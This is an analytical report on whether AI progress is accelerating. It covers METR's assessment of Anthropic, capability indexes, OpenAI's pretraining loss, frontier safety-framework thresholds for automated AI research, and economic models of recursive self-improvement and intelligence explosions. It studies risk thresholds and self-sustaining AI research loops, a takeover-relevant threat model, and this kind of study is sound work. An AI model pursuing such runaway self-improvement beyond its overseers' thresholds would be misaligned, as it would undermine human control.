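A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI looks for the values of C, D and a that best fit all the results it has collected. The table gives the expected scores of three invented models on two invented benchmarks, using a = 0.1.

| Model's ability | Easy benchmark (D = 140) | Hard benchmark (D = 155) |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 73% | 38% |
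| 160 | 88% | 62% |
| 170 | 95% | 82% |

Each model is ten points better on the index than the one before. The easy benchmark alone can make progress look slower, because scores on it rise by 15 percentage points and then by 7. The index corrects for this. It can also compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as other models were tested on both. For example, a model that scored 88% on the easy benchmark has the same ability as one that scored 62% on the hard one, even if those are their only known scores.

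The method assumes that a single number can describe a model's ability, which is as doubtful here as it is for scores of progress toward AGI. If a new model is much better at coding and no better at anything else, how much it rises on the index depends on how many of the benchmarks test coding. Anthropic calculates its own version, called AECI. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd guesses that AECI contains more coding and agent tasks, while mathematics drives more of the progress at the top of Epoch AI's index. The two indexes could therefore show different accelerations for the same models without either being wrong.

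Equal gains in points also may not represent equal progress. Epoch AI's scale sets GPT-5 at 150, but going from 150 to 160 may not take as much research as going from 140 to 150, or be as useful. "Twice as fast" on an index means only twice as many points a year. If points get harder to gain, a company whose score rises at a constant rate is actually speeding up.

### Measuring a change of slope

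To look for an acceleration, an analyst can fit two straight lines that meet at some date T. If the index rises by b points a year before that date and by b + c points a year after it, then:

acceleration = (b + c)/b

A few of Epoch AI's scores show how sensitive this ratio can be.

| Model | Release | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31 March 2025 | 144.6 |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 147.1 |
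| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 153.1 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March 2026 | 158.6 |

The score rose by 6 points in the 216 days between o3 and Gemini 3 Pro, or about 10 points a year. It then rose by 5.5 points in 107 days, or about 19 points a year, an acceleration of 1.85 times. If the calculation starts from Gemini 2.5 Pro, released two weeks before o3, the acceleration is only 1.4 times.

The scores are also uncertain. Epoch AI's interval for Gemini 3 Pro runs from 151.3 to 155.1. The acceleration since o3 would be 3.5 at the bottom of that interval, while progress would have slowed slightly at the top. A proper analysis uses many more models, so each score matters less. But a single company releases only a handful of leading models in a year, so its pace is hard to measure.

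The evidence is clearer over longer periods. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index had risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. It also found a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizon from October 2024. Both roughly coincide with the arrival of reasoning models, which companies train with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. But an index built from a benchmark called WeirdML V2, another of the measures Epoch AI tested, showed no acceleration. That benchmark gives a model only five attempts to submit working code, and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions. If so, a real acceleration can still be limited to the kinds of work that companies train their models to do.

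### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

In its November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, METR tried to measure a single company's pace of AI progress from the inside. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed employees about fifteen times and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute (the computing power used to train models), headcount and AI use. The data covered unreleased models. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR still lacked unrestricted access to those models and to the company's systems.

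METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The main published evidence for this is AECI.

| Calculation | Acceleration since October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main estimate | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 |
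| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

By the main estimate, Anthropic made about as much progress in the last year as it would have made in two years at its earlier pace. The 95% interval covers only the noise left after METR chose a method of analysis. The choice of method matters more, since one defensible choice gives an acceleration of just 1.1. Anthropic's own estimates had been rising gradually before METR finished. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 gave an acceleration of 1.5 or more about six weeks earlier, and that a later document for a Haiku model gave about 1.7. The figure reached 1.9 when METR added more unreleased models.

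METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the rise since then look too steep. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, so those developers' scores would overstate their progress. Only the first explanation would weaken the case that Anthropic has sped up.

METR also guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, though it calls this judgment substantially uncertain. If Anthropic's pace has risen to 1.9 times its earlier rate, AI accounts for 0.72 of the 0.9 increase, and without it Anthropic would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though researchers described "signs of life".

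Readers have to take the 80% largely on trust. Anthropic could remove any nonpublic information, and it removed key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The company said it withheld confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. Mowshowitz infers, perhaps correctly, that the hidden case is stronger than the published one, but METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to put it together.

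METR is also not fully independent. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR acknowledges that criticising redactions could lead to it losing access in future. Midway through the work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety. None of this gives METR an obvious reason to exaggerate the acceleration, and the finding was awkward for Anthropic, whose chief executive was calling for a slowdown.

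### Separating AI from other causes

An input can explain an acceleration only if it began to grow faster. Anthropic had been adding chips and staff for years, and that steady growth already contributed to its earlier pace of progress. The test for computing power is therefore whether training compute grew faster after October 2025. METR says it is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. A complete check would also cover the chips researchers use for experiments, because a team with twice as many chips can test more ideas even if its final training runs grow no faster than before.

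The same test works for staff. If headcount doubled each year both before and after October 2025, hiring can't explain a change in pace unless the new hires were much better than the existing staff. METR examined headcount data as part of its assessment.

Tuning to benchmarks is harder to rule out. If Anthropic began training Claude on more tasks that resemble those in the index, the score would rise faster without an equal gain on other tasks. An evaluator could write new tests, keep them secret, and give them to both old and new models. If the new tests showed the same acceleration, tuning would be an unlikely explanation. New, harder tests would also be useful because METR warns that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated.

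A single large jump can also look like a change of pace. Claude Mythos Preview was the first of a new family of Anthropic models above Opus, and *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimated that Anthropic had made half a year's normal progress in the two months before it. Spread over a year, those four extra months of progress would produce an apparent acceleration of 1.33, well short of 1.9. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one fits the data quite well. That would mean Anthropic has sped up, but by less than METR's main estimate.

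Anthropic may also simply have caught up with OpenAI. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a thread still running when METR's assessment appeared, looks at each company's models separately and attributes the 2024 acceleration in Epoch AI's index to OpenAI, which introduced reasoning models first. Anthropic's pace did not change that year, but it roughly doubled in late 2025, much as OpenAI's had before. Nobody credited AI agents with OpenAI's doubling, because the agents of 2024 weren't good enough to help much. If a new training method could double OpenAI's pace, Anthropic's later adoption of it could have doubled Anthropic's pace too.

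This argument fits the lower estimate of 1.4 well, because including every developer puts OpenAI's faster progress into the earlier period. METR partly agrees, since it thinks causes other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration of late 2025. But METR also thinks AI causes most of the acceleration now. If both are true and the pace stayed at about double, the gains from other causes must have faded as AI's contribution grew to replace them. That could have happened if, for example, the easy improvements from reinforcement learning had run out by the spring. It would still be quite a coincidence, and Cotra (2026) notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that METR's reasons for believing it are redacted.

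The most convincing test would be for Anthropic to pick half of its research teams at random, have them work for two months with the models of a year ago, and compare how much each half improved the next model per unit of computing power. The company is unlikely to agree because this would delay its work, and its researchers probably wouldn't like it either, given that some programmers withheld tasks from METR's trial. A contest with fixed rules is a more practical source of similar evidence. In the NanoGPT speedrun, people compete to train a small language model to a set standard in the least time on the same chips. In April 2026, METR classified the contributions to this contest as human or AI. Because the chips and the target stay the same, more computing power for the final run can't explain faster progress, and each improvement has a known author. However, an improvement to a tiny model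 may do nothing for a large one.

### A steady index at Google

Decrypt reported that Google's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, according to figures Google gave in October 2026. If AI help were enough to double the pace of progress, Google DeepMind should be speeding up too, since AI writes most of its production code. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, and Google attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment.

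Seven weeks later, the company seemed to give a different explanation. In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads Google DeepMind, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International. He used the term loosely to mean AI that helps build its successors.

The two statements are compatible. AI can help a great deal while the pace stays the same, because ideas get harder to find and a research team needs more help each year to keep up. Suppose Google's pace would have fallen by a fifth without AI, and AI makes its research 1.25 times as productive. The index would then rise exactly as fast as before, even though AI was a major factor in every gain. So we can't tell from the index alone whether AI contributes a little or a lot. A steady index does show that AI had not yet produced an acceleration that Google's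 measure could detect.

### Loss at OpenAI

OpenAI published a different measure in November 2026. During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token in a text, and its loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen:

loss = −(average of ln p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A model that always gives the right token a 50% chance has a loss of 0.69, and at 60% the loss is 0.51. Some researchers instead report perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. Unlike benchmark scores, loss doesn't saturate suddenly, and a company can measure it on the same text for years.

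OpenAI reported the loss of 13 models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed sample of its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two lines to the data, with a break in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and by about 0.156 a year after it, which is 7.1 times as fast. METR's estimates of the speedup range from four to ten times, depending on how it fits the trend, according to a Swedish news report, Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

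gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that the sevenfold acceleration came mostly from OpenAI benefiting from earlier work, not from research becoming seven times as fast. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years. Then a model known as Spud arrived around March 2026, which Brockman described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. With its pretraining problems solved, OpenAI could apply the ideas it had accumulated, using computing power that was already available for them.

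A rough calculation shows how much difference this could make. Loss fell by about 0.125 between February and late November. Suppose half of that fall came from ideas that researchers worked out in 2024 and 2025 but couldn't use until later. If those ideas had lowered the loss as researchers found them, it would have fallen by about 0.053 a year in 2024 and 2025 and about 0.078 a year since. The rate would have risen 1.5-fold instead of 7.1-fold. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether half is the right proportion. AI may also have contributed, but gw's account can explain the acceleration without it, so the sevenfold figure is weak evidence of a contribution from AI until someone rules that account out.

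OpenAI's pretraining loss shows a break in early 2026, but neither Epoch AI's benchmark index nor the METR Capability Index, introduced in November, shows a matching one. In a note of 5 December, METR researchers suggest that models differ in how well they use long outputs, such as pages of reasoning before an answer, as well as in how well they predict text. Using long outputs well raises benchmark scores, but pretraining loss doesn't measure this skill. The researchers offer as a possible explanation that OpenAI's models advanced mainly through better use of long outputs at some times and through better prediction at others, so benchmark performance improved steadily while the loss did not.

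In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to OpenAI's figures by publishing his company's loss curve. He points out that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the second stage of training. Techkoll reports him as saying that when companies scaled up that stage, scores on Epoch AI's index rose a lot and loss hardly moved. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026. The speedup is less clear than OpenAI's, perhaps because Anthropic's loss had kept falling through the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. The companies measure loss on different texts, so comparing the curves doesn't show which has the better models.

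### Discoveries and everyday work

Indexes and loss describe models, and another approach is to count what people achieve with them. METR's *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?* (August 2026), by Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush, looks for signs in public records that language models had sped up the rate of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms.

A count of discoveries avoids the arbitrary points of an index, and nobody can raise it by training a model on old exam questions. But it depends on how hard people look. If a company sets a thousand agents to search old software for security holes, the number of reported holes will rise sharply even if the agents are no better than last year's. The kind of discovery also matters, because a better algorithm may make AI training cheaper, while a security hole in a web server does nothing for AI research. The mathematics record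 has also changed a great deal since August, but faster progress in mathematics is weak evidence that companies are building better models faster.

Naam found that benchmark horizons are more than 30 times as long as those OpenAI and Google see in their own work, which casts doubt on every measure based on benchmarks. With a gap that large, even if an index started rising twice as fast, it might make little difference to the people who use the models.

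However, his comparison concerns the level of ability, not how fast it grows. OpenAI's internal success rates allow a rough check of the growth. By October 2026, its agents succeeded on 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 23% in March on tasks half as long. Applying METR's kind of curve to OpenAI's success rates for both lengths suggests that the length of task at a given success rate grew about four- or fivefold in those seven months, doubling every three to four months. That is close to the recent pace on METR's own benchmark.

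The calculation is crude, and researchers gave agents a different mix of tasks in October than in March. Still, it suggests that Naam is right about how far benchmarks are ahead of real work, and that real work is advancing at a similar speed from a much lower starting point. There are no comparable records from 2024 or early 2025, so the calculation can't show whether progress in real work has accelerated.

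By now the estimates of how much the pace has changed cover an enormous range.

| Models | Yardstick | Change in pace |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's | AECI since October 2025 | 1.9 times as fast |
| All developers' | AECI since October 2025 | 1.4 times as fast |
| Google's | Internal capability index | No significant change |
| OpenAI's | Pretraining loss since February 2026 | 7.1 times as fast |
| OpenAI's | Epoch AI's and METR's indexes, early 2026 | No matching break |

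The last two rows describe the same company at the same time. OpenAI's 7.1 and Anthropic's 1.9 are based on different measures, so comparing them shows very little about which company is closer to recursive self-improvement.

### What the companies have promised to watch for

Each of the three companies has a safety framework, a document that describes the precautions the company will take once its models reach certain thresholds. All three have thresholds for AI that does AI research, but the thresholds measure different things.

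| Framework | Threshold | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (July 2026) | Capabilities improve twice as fast, plausibly because of AI | The fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025), acceleration | AI has been the means of substantially speeding up AI progress | Historical rates |
| The same, automation | AI can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost | Human teams |
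| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025), "High" | AI helps each researcher as much as a very capable mid-career engineer would | The same researchers in 2024 |
| The same, "Critical" | AI research is fully automated, as shown by a superhuman research agent or by a new generation of models in a fifth of the usual time, for several months | The pace in 2024 |

Anthropic's test does not depend on who does the work, so a company could pass it with people making every decision, as long as AI sped them up enough. The test therefore covers rapid acceleration before full automation, which METR had criticised Anthropic's February 2026 risk report for overlooking. By contrast, a company whose AI did 95% of every team's work would remain below Google's automation threshold, even if its research had become many times faster.

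OpenAI defines its "High" threshold by uplift, equivalent to giving each researcher a capable engineer as an assistant. Read roughly, the company's survey about giving up colleagues for access to agents implied that agents added about two-thirds of a person to each team member. If an assistant adds one whole person, OpenAI was two-thirds of the way to "High" on that measure. A real assistant probably adds less, because researchers have to spend time explaining what they want, so the threshold may be closer than that.

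The "Critical" threshold includes a test of pace that is much stricter than Anthropic's, requiring a fivefold acceleration instead of a twofold one. Whether OpenAI meets it again depends on the measure. OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times as fast as before for most of 2026, but its acceleration on a capability index was far short of fivefold. Loss is a poor measure for this test because the framework's example of a new generation is the step from o1 to o3, which came largely from reinforcement learning, and loss hardly reflects those gains.

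The choice of baseline can change whether a company meets a threshold, even when everyone uses the same index. Suppose a company's score rose by 8 points a year until early 2024, by 15 points a year until late 2025, and by 24 points a year since, and that AI caused all of the latest increase. Its current pace is 1.6 times that of the middle period, which falls short of Anthropic's threshold, and three times that of the years before 2024. Both figures are far below "Critical". Google's framework doesn't specify how much counts as "substantially" or which historical years to use, so the same company could report that it had reached Google's acceleration threshold or that it hadn't.

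### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic's threshold is the most precise of these, and its models are already close enough to it to cause disagreement. In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, which METR was able to read. Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true factor could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

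The public sentence accurately reported the central estimate, but it was misleading because a reader would probably not guess that the estimate was so close to the threshold. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. When a measurement is this uncertain, the difference between 1.97 and 2 has no scientific meaning, but it can determine whether a company says it has reached its threshold.

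METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the models that Anthropic had on 15 July. METR agreed with Anthropic that these models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. The two judgments are consistent because the threshold is meant to be crossed before the risk becomes high.

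Anthropic had moved closer to METR's position by November. Cotra reports that in the filing for its share sale, the company told investors it "may imminently meet" the threshold of dramatic acceleration. She thinks it has already crossed it. By her account, the threshold is met under Anthropic's policy if overall progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much, and if AI's help could plausibly explain this better than growth in computing power or other inputs. METR's estimate of a roughly twofold acceleration seems to meet the first condition, and its attribution of most of that acceleration to AI seems to meet the second.

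Whether Anthropic has crossed its line depends heavily on how strictly one reads the second condition. If the pace has doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have made progress 1.8 times as fast. For AI alone to double the pace at the same 80% share, the total acceleration would have to be 2.25. It also depends on the baseline. If nostalgebraist is right that new training methods doubled OpenAI's pace in 2024 without much help from AI, the fastest pace before AI contributed much was arguably OpenAI's, not Anthropic's. The acceleration would then be closer to the 1.4 that METR found with all developers included. Cotra's reading is more natural for a company's policy about itself, but the evidence that Anthropic has crossed its line is weaker than "twice as fast" makes it sound.

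Google concluded that its models had not reached its thresholds. That follows from a steady index and from the 88% of code changes that still needed a person. It doesn't conflict with METR's conclusion about Anthropic, because the two asked different questions. Google asked whether its own progress had substantially sped up and whether AI could replace a whole research team, while METR asked whether Anthropic's progress might have doubled. A company with Anthropic's index could also have concluded that it had not reached Google's automation threshold, because METR found that AI at Anthropic could not yet do the most important parts of model training by itself.

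OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed thresholds that would apply regardless of whether AI, people or chips had produced the improvement. Companies would set "common limits" based on loss and other measurements, and each would commit not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan welcomes the idea of shared measures but objects to relying on loss. A company under a limit on loss alone could keep making its models much more capable through reinforcement learning while its loss barely changed.

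## Economic models linking automated work to faster progress

Economic models try to predict an acceleration in AI progress from the share of research that AI does, whereas a company that tracks its pace of progress detects one only after it has begun. The same share can lead to very different predictions. By Amdahl's law, automating 99% of research could make it 100 times as fast. In a 2026 model by Kwa that also includes computing power, 99% automation makes research only about 2.6 times as fast if nothing else changes. In other models, full automation starts a loop in which progress keeps speeding up even without more chips. Most of the disagreement is about how well extra researchers can make up for a shortage of chips, and how quickly new ideas get harder to find.

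### Ten times the researchers, the same chips

Economists often use a formula in which two inputs can partly replace each other:

Y = (aL^p + (1 − a)K^p)^(1/p)

Here Y is the speed of research, L is the labour of people and AI systems, and K is the computing power available for experiments. All three equal 1 today. The weight a, between 0 and 1, sets how much labour matters, and p sets how easily labour and computing power can replace each other. At p = 1, the two are fully interchangeable. As p approaches 0, the formula becomes L^a × K^(1 − a), the form Greenblatt used to convert staff speed into research speed. When p is below 0, a shortage of either input limits Y.

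Suppose automation gives a company ten times as much research labour, its computing power stays the same, and a is 0.5. At p = −1, the labour term is 0.5 × 1/10, or 0.05, so the speed of research, Y, is 1/(0.05 + 0.5), or about 1.8. The table shows Y for other values.

| p | 2 times the labour | 10 times | 1,000 times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.33 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 1.38 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
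| −0.2 | 1.40 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| Approaching 0 | 1.41 | 3.2 | 32 | No limit |
| 0.5 | 1.46 | 4.3 | 266 | No limit |

Suppose a laboratory's chips are all busy. If p is very negative, new researchers mostly write experiments that wait in a queue. They can still help by choosing better experiments, but that benefit runs out. If p is positive, they can keep replacing experiments with thought, for example by learning more from old results, testing ideas on much smaller models or stopping hopeless runs early.

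Doubling the labour gives almost the same result for every value of p, but multiplying it by 1,000 gives results from 2 to 266, depending on p. A company could therefore know exactly how much its last round of hiring helped and still have little idea what 1,000 times as much AI labour would do.

The weight a also matters. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* quotes a researcher on Google DeepMind's Gemini team, who guessed that ten times more computing power would make the programme about five times faster. If p is close to 0, this implies that a is about 0.3, so ten times the labour would only double the speed. But the guess is equally consistent with an a of 0.5 and a p of about 0.8, in which case ten times the labour would help as much as ten times the computing power.

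### When ideas get harder to find

The formula gives the speed of research at one moment. Whether progress keeps accelerating also depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. Software is twice as efficient if it gets the same results with half the computing power.

Suppose AI does all the research and chips for experiments are not a constraint. Each time software efficiency doubles, the company can run twice as many AI researchers on the same hardware. If r is 0.5, each doubling takes four times as much work as the one before, so the doubled workforce needs twice as long. If r is 2, each doubling takes only 1.4 times as much work, so the doubled workforce finishes it in less time.

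| Doubling of software efficiency | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 24 months | 12 months | 8.5 months |
| Third | 48 months | 12 months | 6 months |
| Fourth | 96 months | 12 months | 4.2 months |

An r above 1 therefore gives self-sustaining acceleration. With an r of 2, the doubling times add up to less than three and a half years however many doublings there are, so the formula implies infinite efficiency by then. In reality, software would reach some physical limit first. The table also assumes that doubling the number of researchers doubles the amount of useful work, although some researchers would probably duplicate each other's work.

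Limited computing power makes the condition stricter. As p approaches 0, doubling labour multiplies research speed by only 2^a, so acceleration requires a × r to be above 1. With an a of 0.5, r must be above 2. If p is below 0, research speed has a ceiling, and progress eventually slows as ideas get harder to find, however high r is. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) derive one exception, in which ideas get easier to find as software improves. A fixed number of human researchers would then be enough to start an explosion, which they find implausible.

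The evidence on r is mixed. Eth and Davidson's 2025 study of software found that ideas get harder to find, so any self-sustaining acceleration would have to come from AI adding to the research effort. They assumed a p of 0, and Davidson later judged that r was comfortably high enough for acceleration under that assumption. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, made the same assumption but reached a different result. Their growth figures for an AI company imply an r of about 0.96, but they give labour a weight of only a third, which cuts the effective return to about 0.32, far below the 1 that acceleration needs.

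### One dataset, two opposite estimates

Economists usually report substitution as an elasticity, which equals 1/(1 − p). An elasticity above 1 means p is positive and there is no ceiling. Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They looked at how much more computing power the companies used per employee when computing power became cheaper relative to wages.

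They estimated an elasticity of 2.58, which corresponds to a p of 0.61. When they replaced raw computing power with the number of experiments close in size to the company's largest models, the estimate fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without more experiments.

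The same data can support both results because the price of a unit of computing power fell relative to wages, while the largest models grew so fast that the price of an experiment near their size rose. Meanwhile, companies shifted their spending from wages to computing power. They were switching to something that had become cheaper if the relevant input was raw computing power, but if it was large experiments, they were spending more on something that had become more expensive, presumably because they couldn't do without it.

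The second estimate has a serious weakness. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing power, so they assumed it was always a third of the computing power used for training. This implies that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed. If the true ratio changed over time, the result could be badly distorted, though a constant ratio other than a third would do no harm.

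The first estimate also depends on how chip prices are calculated, and a different method lowers it from 2.58 to 0.89. Whitfill and Wu call this qualitatively similar, but an elasticity of 0.89 means that p is about −0.12, which would limit research to roughly 325 times today's speed if a is 0.5. The 0.89 estimate is too uncertain to show that such a limit exists, but it does show that the data can't establish whether p is positive or negative.

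### The argument over a bottleneck

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, from early 2025, that the need for experiments is a bottleneck in AI research. If research needed only researchers' effort, they would consider a runaway loop about as likely as not. Among the kinds of software they compared, AI had both the fastest growth in computing power for experiments and the fastest improvement in efficiency, each by a factor of three to four a year, and they doubt this is a coincidence.

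They had no good estimate of the elasticity for AI research, so they used one from US manufacturing, where the inputs are workers and machines. That elasticity is 0.7, which corresponds to a p of about −0.4. They argue that a loop with such a bottleneck would die out before software became ten times more efficient. They also note that decades of better programming tools and laboratory equipment had automated parts of research without an explosion of progress. METR has since found a roughly twofold acceleration at Anthropic, which weakens this point but is still compatible with a p of −0.4.

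Davidson replied in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that studies of other industries typically cover about twofold changes in the ratio of labour to capital, while a runaway loop would change it by many factors of ten. Those studies also measure the effect of more workers, not smarter or faster ones. In a survey he cites, eight AI researchers gave a median estimate that AI would progress six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. Fast automated researchers might also reorganise their work in weeks, whereas a factory may take years to reorganise around extra labour.

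Davidson's best argument is that better software also saves computing power on experiments. If experiments and AI researchers each need half as much computing power, a company can run twice as many of both. L and K both double, so research speed doubles whatever p is, and the ceiling disappears. Sceptics can answer that companies use better software to build stronger models, and that progress depends on the number of experiments near the size of the largest model. Davidson replies that the number of such experiments the world could run has fallen over the past decade, because the largest training runs have grown faster than the total supply of computing power. If these experiments were a hard limit, software progress should have slowed. This is good evidence against a very negative p, but weaker evidence against a mild bottleneck, because the number of researchers grew a great deal in the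 same period and could have made up for it.

He also finds the ceiling implied by a p of −0.4 implausibly low, since even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers could not make software improve six times as fast as today. He thinks a p between −0.2 and 0 is most likely. His evidence for this is his own reasoning and conversations with AI researchers about what such a workforce could do, which is little better than an elasticity from manufacturing. He gives a 10–40% chance that software alone could produce a gain equivalent to 100,000 times more training compute in under a year.

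A shortage of computing power for training could also stop the loop. Many past improvements in AI algorithms have helped large training runs more than small ones, so AI with fixed hardware might invent better algorithms that are useless without bigger runs. But researchers may have looked for such algorithms because they expected more chips every year, and an AI with a fixed supply would have a reason to look for different ones. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses a model in which investment in computing power also drives software progress. In this model, if growth in computing power slows, growth in the time horizon slows in proportion. The model assumes that a software-only explosion can't happen, so it isn't evidence against one.

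### How strong the loop is now

The debate over p would matter less if someone could measure the whole loop directly. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a paper first announced in July, break it into three factors:

strength of loop = r × (research gain per index point) × (index points gained from better software)

The points are those of the Epoch Capabilities Index. If the product is above 1, AI progress accelerates without any more staff or chips.

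Cunningham and colleagues set r at 1 because software efficiency and the inputs to research both roughly tripled each year. They estimate that a model gains about 6.5 points when training compute multiplied by software efficiency rises by a factor of e (about 2.7). With these values, the product is above 1 if each extra point makes research at least 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scored one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 had raised its research productivity by 15%.

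The actual gain was probably smaller. Opus 4.8 scored 16 points higher than the Claude model released with Claude Code in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on programmers' productivity. Even if the fourfold gain in Anthropic's later poll were real, it would average only about 9% per point over those 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop doesn't yet sustain itself.

That conclusion depends heavily on r. They also cite Anson Ho of Epoch AI, who estimates that software efficiency grows tenfold a year. That rate would raise r to about 2.1 if research inputs still grew threefold. The table combines both growth rates with three estimates of researchers' uplift.

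| Uplift since February 2025 | Loop strength, software improving 3 times a year | 10 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (Anthropic's poll) | 0.56 | 1.18 |
| 2.5 (Kwa) | 0.37 | 0.78 |
| 1.55 (Greenblatt) | 0.18 | 0.37 |

Only the most generous combination is above 1. All six figures are probably too high because uplift for staff is counted as an equal gain in research.

An average over 16 points can also hide faster recent growth. If uplift had reached only 1.5 (the figure from Anthropic's August 2025 survey) after the first eight points, rising to 4 over the next eight would mean a gain of about 13% per point, close to the threshold. In a METR (2026) note presenting the paper, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham describe the calibration as a loose first draft and don't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

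A feedback loop can also be strong at first and then weaken. If AI can improve only some parts of a model's training, the other parts soon limit further gains, as in Amdahl's law. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an agent to a robot that helps pick apples but takes only the low-hanging ones. In METR's tests on the NanoGPT speedrun, agents found improvements cheaply at first but made little further progress after spending a few thousand dollars per run. People kept finding improvements at a cost of roughly $2,500 per 1% of extra speed.

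Better models could also strengthen the loop by bringing in revenue, which pays for more chips and data. Cunningham and colleagues show that this can produce a self-sustaining acceleration even when the software loop is too weak to do so by itself. The acceleration would be slower, because companies have to build data centres and sell their products first.

### A model that reaches 99% around 2032

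The automation share itself grows as AI improves. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Kwa uses two equations to describe how the share and the speed of research affect each other:

f = 1/(1 + (E/(C × S))^v)

growth of S = (L/(1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

Here f is the share of research tasks that AI has automated, C is computing power and S is software efficiency. E is the level of C × S at which AI can do half the tasks, and v sets how quickly f rises as C × S grows. In the second equation, L is human labour. People work only on the tasks that AI can't do, so their effort on each of those tasks rises by a factor of 1/(1 − f). The exponents α and ζ give the returns to labour and computing power, and β sets how fast ideas get harder to find.

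Kwa's model starts with f between 25% and 50% in January 2026, when software efficiency is growing fivefold a year. Computing power grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and more slowly afterwards. Human labour doubles each year until 2029, then grows by 10% a year. In the median simulation, f reaches 99% in 2032. In most simulations, research output is 300 to 3,000 times its starting level by 2035.

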